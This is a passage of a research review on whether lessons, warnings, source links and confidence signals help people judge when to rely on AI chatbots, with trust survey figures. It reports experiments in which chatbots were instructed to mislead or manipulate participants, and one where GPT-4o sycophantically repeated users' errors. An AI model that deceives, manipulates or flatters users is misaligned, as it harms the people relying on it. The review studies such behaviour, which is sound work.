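The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles written for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Puppart and Aru had chosen four right answers and four wrong ones. For each puzzle, pupils could use GPT-4o's answer or choose from four others.

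| | Control text (17 pupils) | Lesson (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response threshold, c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was (p = 0.025). The last two rows are calculated by treating each group's averages as acceptance rates. By these measures, pupils who had the lesson were less willing to accept the AI's advice and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

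If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one were equally harmful, the break-even formula implies that the lesson would do more good than harm only if ChatGPT were right less than about 29% of the time. Few people would want to use a chatbot that inaccurate. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the figure would be about 80%.

The sample is so small that these calculations are only an illustration. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for overreliance from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, and for underreliance from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. At the favourable ends of both intervals, the lesson would do more good than harm with any system that is right less than about 92% of the time, but at the unfavourable ends it would do harm with any system. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils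 who read the lesson in under 30 seconds but report no such rule for the control text, so the remaining groups may have differed in how careful they were.

The test exaggerated how often ChatGPT is wrong, which may have made pupils stricter than they would be at home. It also gave them little chance to use what they had learned. The lesson advised them to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to ask for its reasoning, but the test showed them screenshots, so they could do neither.

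The lesson's content may have caused some of the harm. It taught pupils that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple mathematical and logical problems. All eight puzzles were of that kind, so the warning applied equally to the right answers and the wrong ones. The lesson also taught that mistakes are unpredictable, so pupils had no way to choose which answers to doubt. The warning about simple maths has also quickly become less accurate, because leading models now make far fewer such mistakes.

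Some of the wrong answers contained visible clues that they were wrong. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its conclusion anyway. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer helped pupils little because they usually couldn't find the right one. They found it only 22 times out of 69, not much better than guessing among four options.

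Puppart and Aru doubted that the lesson had put pupils off ChatGPT in general, because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall by seven points, and the study was too small to show whether that was chance. They recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks a chatbot does reliably.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, collected many more decisions from 131 German speakers, some in a laboratory at Paderborn University and some online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. Others tried to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. Each participant judged 216 images without help and, on another day, 216 with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers actually controlled the advice's accuracy, which was about 90% at the start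 and end but fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% in the middle. It averaged about 80% over the whole session.

Before the advice began, all participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. Half also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Told about errors | Also told to be cautious |
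|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Right advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |

These rates give a d′ of about 1.17 without the instruction and 1.19 with it, which is almost no difference. Both groups decided correctly about 79% of the time, slightly less often than they would have by accepting every piece of advice.

Peters and Scharlau write in their summary that the instruction worsened performance, but their later description of no change with a slight tendency to worsen fits the figures better. Between the session without advice and the session with it, d′ improved by 0.85 in the cautious group and 0.89 in the other, with overlapping intervals. The cautious group gained clearly less from right advice, and its small protection against wrong advice could have been due to chance. The instruction helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

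This was a mild test, since the comparison group also knew that the AI made errors. It shows only that a single extra reminder to be careful added nothing. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which showing users a disclaimer about a chatbot's limits before the conversation did not change what they thought of its answers.

They also asked people several times how much they trusted the advice. Trust did not clearly change when accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, but it dropped when accuracy fell further. When accuracy returned to 90%, trust stayed low, yet people used the advice as well as they had at the start. If the public responds to better chatbots in the same way, surveys may still show low trust after people have gone back to using the advice well.

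### Earlier warnings that seemed to work

Two earlier experiments had better results with short texts. Puppart and Aru report that a brief warning significantly reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin. The warning said that a machine-learning model may perform worse on data unlike the data it learned from. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes the same result and adds that people relied less on the model for such unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru also report that a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

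Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and that people may trust a real chatbot differently. A person using one of those older prediction models could perhaps see that a case was unusual, but hardly any member of the public knows which questions are unlike a chatbot's training data. Chiang and Yin's warning is still a useful example of a message that names the conditions under which the advice gets worse.

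Teaching people about AI can also make them rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI handed 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI improved people's results on average, so the extra reliance probably helped them. But the AI gave so little bad advice that the researchers could not tell whether reading about AI would also increase reliance on a system that was often wrong.

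Comparisons between people who already know a lot about AI and people who don't are weaker evidence. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The two groups may have differed in many other ways, and following a recommendation is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong.

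### Practice on a few questions

He and colleagues ran their own experiment with 249 people, using difficult logic questions about short passages of text. Participants chose one of four options, saw the AI's choice and could then change theirs. They did this for two rounds of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each round. Between the rounds, everyone answered four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. For half of the participants, these four questions served as a tutorial that showed them the right answer after each question and, if they had chosen wrongly, explained why their choice was wrong.

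The tutorial did not significantly change accuracy or any measure of reliance in the second round. Across both rounds, people averaged 57% of the questions right, while the AI alone got 67%. Highlighting the phrases that had most influenced the AI's choice did not help either.

He and colleagues then divided people by how well they had judged their own first-round scores. The 50 people in the tutorial group who had overestimated their scores seemed to benefit. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 36% of the time after the tutorial, up from 24%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 52% of the time, up from 29%. These gains did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Among the 37 people who had underestimated their scores, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made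 these people feel superior to the AI by showing them how capable they were.

Luck is a more likely explanation. People who have a lucky round tend to get more right than they think, so they land in the group that underestimated itself, while people who have an unlucky round tend to land in the group that overestimated itself. In the next round, the luck evens out and both groups move towards the average with or without a tutorial. Their second-round scores of 55% and 51% were both fairly close to the overall average. Separating the tutorial's effect from luck would require comparing each group with similar people who had no tutorial.

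### A two-hour workshop at school

The longest lesson in these experiments had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French middle school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they give wrong or incomplete answers. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good response, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt if necessary.

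Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a vague prompt as suggested | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a good prompt as suggested | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
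| Average mark for the final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The differences were statistically significant for vague prompts, follow-up questions and marks, but not for good prompts. Workshop pupils also distinguished more sharply between responses to good and vague prompts when they judged whether the chatbot was correct. Their attitudes to AI hardly changed, and neither these attitudes nor general thinking habits, both measured by questionnaire, predicted how well pupils did.

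Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ from pupils' decisions to accept good or vague prompts. It was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Here d′ measures how well pupils recognise a poor question, which is a related but different skill from recognising a poor answer.

The workshop pupils seem to have learned what to do about a problem as well as how to notice one. Pupils who had not taken the workshop got marks about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own wording than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils' marks were no lower when they did this, so rejecting a good prompt hurt only pupils who did not know how to write another.

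The study has weaknesses that could account for some of these gains. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomizing individual pupils, and did not measure pupils' science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. The researchers took no measurements beyond two days.

### Videos about what a language model is

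A campaign might try to change how people think of AI without mentioning particular errors. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools suited to certain tasks, and the third as companions. In an experiment with 470 Americans, people who watched the companion video were more likely to believe that language models have abilities such as forming intentions. The effect appeared again nine months later among 604 new participants.

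These 604 people also answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, helped by a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction. For example, Theta might write that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned.

People chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched, if any. They agreed with its wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones (80% and 71%), because the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer. The videos therefore had little chance of helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

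Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. Among those who had seen the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. The video seems to have made people pay more attention to contradictions without making them doubt Theta's other answers. Of the short messages, it came closest to improving people's judgement of AI answers.

Sharper attention to contradictions did not help people in this experiment, because contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. Outside the experiment, self-contradictory answers are probably more likely to be wrong, so noticing a contradiction gives people a reason to check. However, people who watched the other two videos showed no such improvement, and Chen and colleagues had not predicted which video would have this effect. Repeating the experiment would show whether the result is reliable.

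### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more active lesson with 274 Americans. For about 15 minutes, participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose the response that people would prefer. After each choice, they saw their score change. The exercises included examples of bias, invented facts and emotional persuasion. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

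Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. It asked some people to donate to the charity Save the Children, asked others for money by any means it could, and recommended hotels to the rest, favouring some hotels over others. No real money changed hands. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower after the role-play (p = 0.045). About 32% of the control group gave in to the manipulative request for money. If the same reduction in odds applied to that request, about 22% would give in after the role-play.

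But the chatbot also became less persuasive when it asked for charity donations or recommended hotels. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have built a general resistance to persuasion, good or bad. They see some signs of discernment, since people who donated after the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot than donors in the control group did. That comparison includes only people the chatbot had persuaded, who may have differed between the two groups. The experiment did not test reliance on right and wrong answers, so its results can't be used to calculate d′.

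People rated their understanding of AI higher after the role-play than after the history video, but those ratings did not explain who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. As in the French school, people's answers to questionnaires about knowledge and trust were of little use in predicting what they did later.

### When the user's question causes the error

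Most of these experiments treat the AI's accuracy as fixed, but it can depend on the person asking. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave 60 people with little chatbot experience a series of survival scenarios. Participants ranked items by usefulness, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. Those who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the model tended to repeat their errors.

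Everyone then watched a video that explained this tendency to agree with users. One group also learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the other learned general prompt-writing tips. After the specific training, the model was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position in its own ranking. But it carried over as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups watched the video, the experiment cannot show whether the video helped.

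In principle, a good lesson could still work this way by raising the share of right answers people receive, which a warning that only makes people doubt answers cannot do. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, in its plan for an experiment on programmers, makes the related argument that when a chatbot makes a mistake because the user left out information, people tend to blame the chatbot and may then ignore its later good advice. It predicts that people who understand AI better will reject more bad advice but return to good advice sooner.

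### Which features help, and which fit in a campaign

The table compares the main experiments on current language models and simulated AI advice.

| Message | Length | Practice with feedback | AI answers that were right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 4 minutes | No | 50% | People rejected more right answers |
| Instruction to be cautious | A few sentences | No | 80% | Almost no change |
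| Tutorial on logic questions | 4 questions | Yes | 67% | No overall change |
| Video on language models as machines | Under 5 minutes | No | 50% | People relied less on contradictory answers |
| Role-play of a model's training | 15 minutes | Yes, but not on judging advice | Not tested | Chatbots persuaded fewer people, for good causes and bad |
| School workshop | 2 hours | Yes | Not tested | Pupils used fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions |

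None of these experiments showed a statistically significant rise in d′ for telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Length alone doesn't explain the differences in results, because the machine video took about as long as the Estonian text and had a better result. The tutorial on logic questions included practice with feedback and made no overall difference, so such practice doesn't guarantee an improvement.

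There is slightly better evidence that having something specific to look for helps. People can learn to notice contradictions in an answer, missing details in a prompt and data unlike the training data, and these signs probably appear more often with bad advice than with good. But the message on contradictions taught people how a language model works without telling them to look for contradictions, so the link between the lesson and the improvement is partly a guess.

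Knowing what to do after becoming suspicious also seems to help. Workshop pupils could rewrite a prompt or ask a follow-up question, whereas the Estonian pupils who rejected a wrong answer mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. The fish advice in Maine worked in a similar way, because it gave women another fish to buy.

A mass campaign could carry some of these features. A poster has room for "Does the answer contradict itself?" or "Tell the chatbot what it needs to know". A five-minute video is much harder to deliver, since most people skipped even a 90-second prebunking advertisement. Participants in the experiments were paid and had to stay on each part of the video until it finished. Practice and discussion need a classroom, a workplace or a website that people choose to visit. An advertisement could direct people to such a website, but those who followed it would probably be people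 who are already careful.

Specific advice goes out of date when models change, as lists of visual clues to deepfakes do. For example, looking for contradictions may help less if newer chatbots contradict themselves less often. Advice to supply missing information may last longer, because even a very good model cannot use facts about the user that it has never received, although future models may prompt users for them.

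In every experiment that measured it, the AI's error rate was at least 20%, so the results may not apply to a system that is wrong 2% of the time. Testing this would take a larger study, because about 85% of people who see eight answers from such a system will see no errors. Researchers could keep errors rare and recruit enough people to measure how the few who see one respond. This would show whether a lesson still helps when mistakes are unusual.

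## Experiments on information shown with each AI answer

Unlike the organisers of a campaign, the makers of a chatbot can attach different information to each answer, such as a link to its source or a sign that the system is unsure. These signals could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which a general message mostly fails to do, if people notice the signals and act on them sensibly.

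### A reminder, highlighted words and a missing answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to an AI's advice in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was right.

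One group read the plain advice. A second group read advice that ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A third saw the words the model had been least sure of highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth read the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Bad advice here means advice that would not have improved that answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving one's answer more than halfway towards it.

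| Advice shown | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

All three changes lowered overreliance on the logic questions. Highlighting and leaving the answer out also seem to have made people reject more good advice, though those increases could be due to chance. If these shares are treated as acceptance rates, d′ on the logic questions is 0.26 for plain advice, 0.36 with highlighting, 0.53 with the answer left out and 0.70 with the reminder. Highlighting therefore mostly made people stricter. On the jars, people who had to work out the estimate themselves followed good and bad advice equally often,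 so their d′ was zero. Many probably didn't think the arithmetic was worth the trouble.

Bo and colleagues conclude that the changes generally reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, which they measure as the share of good advice people follow divided by the share of bad advice they follow. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and only on the logic questions.

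That result is surprising, because the reminder was identical for every answer. It could still have helped by prompting people to use clues they would otherwise have ignored. A person can reread a logical argument and find the flaw, but can check little in a photograph of a jar. The evidence is thin, though, because the ratio rose significantly in only one of 12 comparisons, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for testing so many. The ratio can also rise when people become stricter without getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the plain-advice group had cut its acceptance of bad advice to 37% with the same d′, its ratio would have risen to about 1.27. People also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect regular users to start ignoring it.

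People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had made the right choice. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. This was clearest with highlighting, which also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Only those who saw the reminder gained less confidence from following bad advice than good advice. On the jar task, leaving out the answer was the only change with which confidence rose more after right decisions than after wrong ones.

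The highlighting may have failed partly because it marked uncertainty about the next word rather than factual errors. A language model can assign a low probability to a word in a true statement or a high probability to a word in a false one. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the system chose which words to highlight.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied two features that many chatbots already have, explanations and links to sources. In a test like the one Chen and colleagues later used for their videos, 308 Americans answered eight hard questions with help from the fictional AI Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

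| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the hard questions led people to accept many wrong answers. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links reduced overreliance by 10 points without an explanation and by 6 with one, and underreliance did not rise in either case. Without an explanation, links raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15. Links are the only feature in these experiments with good evidence of reducing one error without increasing the other, so adding them should help however reliable the system is.

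When Theta's answers had links, people who saw no explanation accepted 8.7 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and 6.5 points fewer of the right ones than people who saw one. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, removing the explanation would help only when the system is right less than about 57% of the time.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but opened none. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question. They may simply have been more careful, and even they usually chose a wrong answer when Theta was wrong.

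The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, but links elsewhere may not. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 people said they had rejected answers because there were no links. Doing so makes sense only if answers without links are wrong more often.

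People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves: 70%, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues, which put contradictions in right and wrong answers equally often, suggests that they do.

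### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer the public. It separates reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it), since someone can reject an answer without checking anything. Nearly all of the 18 studies reviewed measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. When a warning changes what people decide, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people checked the answer or just distrusted it.

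General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one experiment, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a message about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that AI had written. Zhou and colleagues found that messages about the risks of health chatbots lowered every kind of trust they measured, including willingness to follow the chatbot's advice and share health information with it, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it.

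Blanchard and colleagues think links work because they make answers easier to check, while an explanation makes an answer feel complete without helping people check it. They also see promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. In one experiment, doing so improved both error-checking and reliance in three domains. A campaign could include such descriptions, but the evidence is limited. No study in the review tested whether people examine some kinds of content, such as prices or medical guidance, more closely than others.

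### Advice that comes later or only on request

Another way to encourage independent judgement is to delay the advice. In three experiments with 77 to 86 people each, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people in Germany whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In one experiment, people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so for about 27% of the pairs of faces. Without it, they did better on pairs the AI had got wrong and worse on pairs it had got right. When they asked for the verdict, they followed it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict always appeared. In another experiment, the verdict always appeared, but people had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked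 seem to have doubted the verdict already, and they then rejected it more often, even when it was right.

In the remaining experiment, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They kept their own answer in 84% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, but also in 41% of those in which it was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

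This last experiment fits that conclusion less well when all the pairs are counted. People rejected a correct verdict on 4.0% of pairs, compared with 5.6% when the verdict always appeared, but they ended up agreeing with a wrong one on 2.8%, compared with 2.1%. Sometimes a person and the AI made the same mistake, so no verdict appeared and nothing prompted the person to think again. Final accuracy was 93.2%, barely above the AI's own.

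The AI's overall accuracy can mislead people about how often it is right when it disagrees with them. It was right on 92.5% of all pairs but in only about 64% of disagreements. People's first answers were right about 88% of the time, so many disagreements arose because the AI was wrong. Someone who knows a subject well should therefore give less weight to a chatbot that contradicts them than its published accuracy suggests.

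### What people learn from experience

People could in principle learn how far to trust an AI without any campaign, by using it and seeing how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on science, logic and probability. Participants discussed some of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to always argue for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

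When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the chatbot that was always wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that was always right. In the experiment that ended with a question people had been unsure about, the unreliable chatbot still persuaded 61% of them after four mistakes in a row, even with feedback.

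In the first two experiments, all participants read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. This general warning did not protect those who got no feedback. But these chatbots had instructions to mislead, so they were probably more persuasive when wrong than an ordinary chatbot would be.

People don't always find out when an AI answer is wrong. The charity founder who budgeted £13 will discover the mistake on the payment page, but someone who asks about a historical date may never find out. A source link can provide that feedback if people open it, but a campaign can't.

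Even with perfect feedback, people learn slowly and carry impressions from one subject to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 Americans ten questions on each of three tasks. The same simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

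People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because a rational person would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task is some evidence of how well it will do on another. Part of the link may also arise because some people give high estimates for everything. But the result suggests that a bad experience with grammar could make someone less willing to take good advice about pictures.

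Within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues calculated the correct adjustment from each person's account of how a right or wrong answer would change their mind. Suppose someone gives the AI a 50% chance of being right and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. After one more right answer, they should raise their estimate to 54.5%, but a typical participant would raise it to about 52.4%.

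*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* also reports that people who scored higher on AI literacy began with more optimistic estimates of the AI's accuracy, and that people's estimates strongly predicted whether they let the AI answer. A campaign that changed those estimates could therefore change behaviour, but it would need to change them separately for each task.

These small steps seem to conflict with older research, cited by Biswas and colleagues, in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even though it was better than they were. Both findings can be true if most people react weakly to a mistake and a minority react strongly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how AI's invented facts had affected their trust. For 49% it had not changed, 20% described a minor drop and 31% a significant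 loss. Some had not known about the problem until they saw the example in the survey, and one of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". These are self-reports, not measurements of behaviour, but they are a reason to be careful with any campaign that shows a striking mistake, because some viewers will probably start to doubt everything AI tells them.

### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

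A confidence signal becomes more useful as errors become rarer, because people can use it to choose the few answers to check. If a system gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong and marks 100 as doubtful, including 14 of the wrong ones, about one marked answer in seven is wrong, compared with one in 150 of the others. A person who checks only the marked answers can skip the other 900 and still catch up to 70% of the errors. If the system marked answers at random, the same effort would catch only about two errors, and people would be less wary of the other 18.

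Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for older prediction systems. The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models answer with near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Confidence scores like these give users almost no more information than a standing notice.

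Larger models are better at estimating the probability that their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A model that says 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

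Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had claimed 83% confidence in every answer. Its lower score means that its confidence helped show which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by claiming 50% confidence every time. Five of the 15 models did worse than someone who guesses among the four options and claims 25% confidence.

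The questions were deliberately awkward. One, for example, asked for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. These scores are therefore weak evidence about everyday use. Companies have since released newer models, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models were not always better calibrated, so the problem may not disappear as accuracy improves.

Models may find it harder to estimate their chance of success on problems at the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. They dropped 13 and asked it to settle the other 87. Its estimates separated the problems it settled from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.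 Such estimates can help people decide which answers to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to justify skipping the check.

### Teaching people to use the signals

A campaign could explain the signals shown with AI answers, for example that a link is useful only if the linked page supports the answer, or that a confidence figure from one system may mean less than the same figure from another. Nobody seems to have tested such a campaign. The closest studies measured the effects of AI literacy lessons, but those lessons mostly explained how models work and fail.

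Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what "open the link" could achieve. People opened at least one link for about 26% of the answers that had them. If a campaign doubled that share, and if opening a link caused the whole difference in results, people would get about 3 more questions in 100 right when the AI was wrong and about 2 more when it was right. Both gains are small and probably overestimated, since careful people were more likely to click. Unlike the effects of a general warning, the gain per click would shrink as the system improved but would not turn into a loss. Opening links would take people about an extra minute each time.

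Teaching people to read confidence figures is riskier. It would do harm with a system like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose confidence was often unjustified, and most people don't know which model they are using. People may also take in little of the figure, as van der Bles and colleagues found when they changed the width of a range around official statistics. Before anyone told the public to use the figures, a company or regulator would have to establish that they were accurate for each system and kind of question.

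A trial could randomly assign people to see the lesson or not, and to see answers with or without links and confidence figures. Half of the answers would be right. The trial would show whether the lesson makes the links and confidence figures more useful than they are alone. Some links would need to lead to pages that don't support the answer. Otherwise, a lesson that taught people to trust any answer with a link would look successful.

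## Surveys of trust in AI and measurements of how reliable it is

To judge whether the public trusts AI too much or too little, researchers have to compare surveys of trust with measurements of how often AI is right. The comparison is difficult because survey results depend on how pollsters word the question, and measured accuracy depends on which system and subject testers choose.

### How much people trust AI

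Most polls find that few people trust AI very much. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how often they could trust information generated by AI. 21% answered "most" or "almost all" of the time, while 49% answered "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Quinnipiac University (2025) had asked the same question eleven months earlier and got almost the same answers. A computer scientist at the university called the earlier result reassuring, a sign of "a healthy amount of skepticism".

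Trust stayed level while AI systems and the number of people using them changed a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in February 2026. Google and OpenAI released new generations of models in the same period. In Lee and See's terms, the public's trust in AI seems to have low temporal specificity.

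Measured trust in AI depends heavily on the answer options a poll offers. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 9% of Americans were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which drew on the same panel of households in November 2025, found that 50% had some or a lot of trust in information from AI. These results are probably consistent, because if most of the remaining 42% in the AP-NORC poll were somewhat confident, about half of Americans had at least moderate trust in both polls. A campaign could quote the 9% to argue that people are already wary, or the 50% to argue that they are too trusting.

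Surveys of trust in AI for health also give different results. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount on health. In a Gallup poll of recent users that PBS reported, about a third trusted the accuracy of AI's health information. Gallup let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 33% did.

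The largest survey outside the United States is a few model generations old. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times reports that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In Australia, 50% used it regularly and 36% were willing to trust it, according to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*.

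### Users and non-users

The national averages combine two groups with very different opinions. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey in several dozen countries, found a gap for news similar to those KFF and NORC found for health and for information in general.

| Trust in | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Information from AI, US, November 2025 | 80% (daily users) | 20% (never used) |
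| Physical health information from AI, US, early 2026 | 69% | 18% |
| Mental health information from AI, US, early 2026 | 62% | 16% |
| News from AI chatbots, many countries, 2026 | 44% | 17% |

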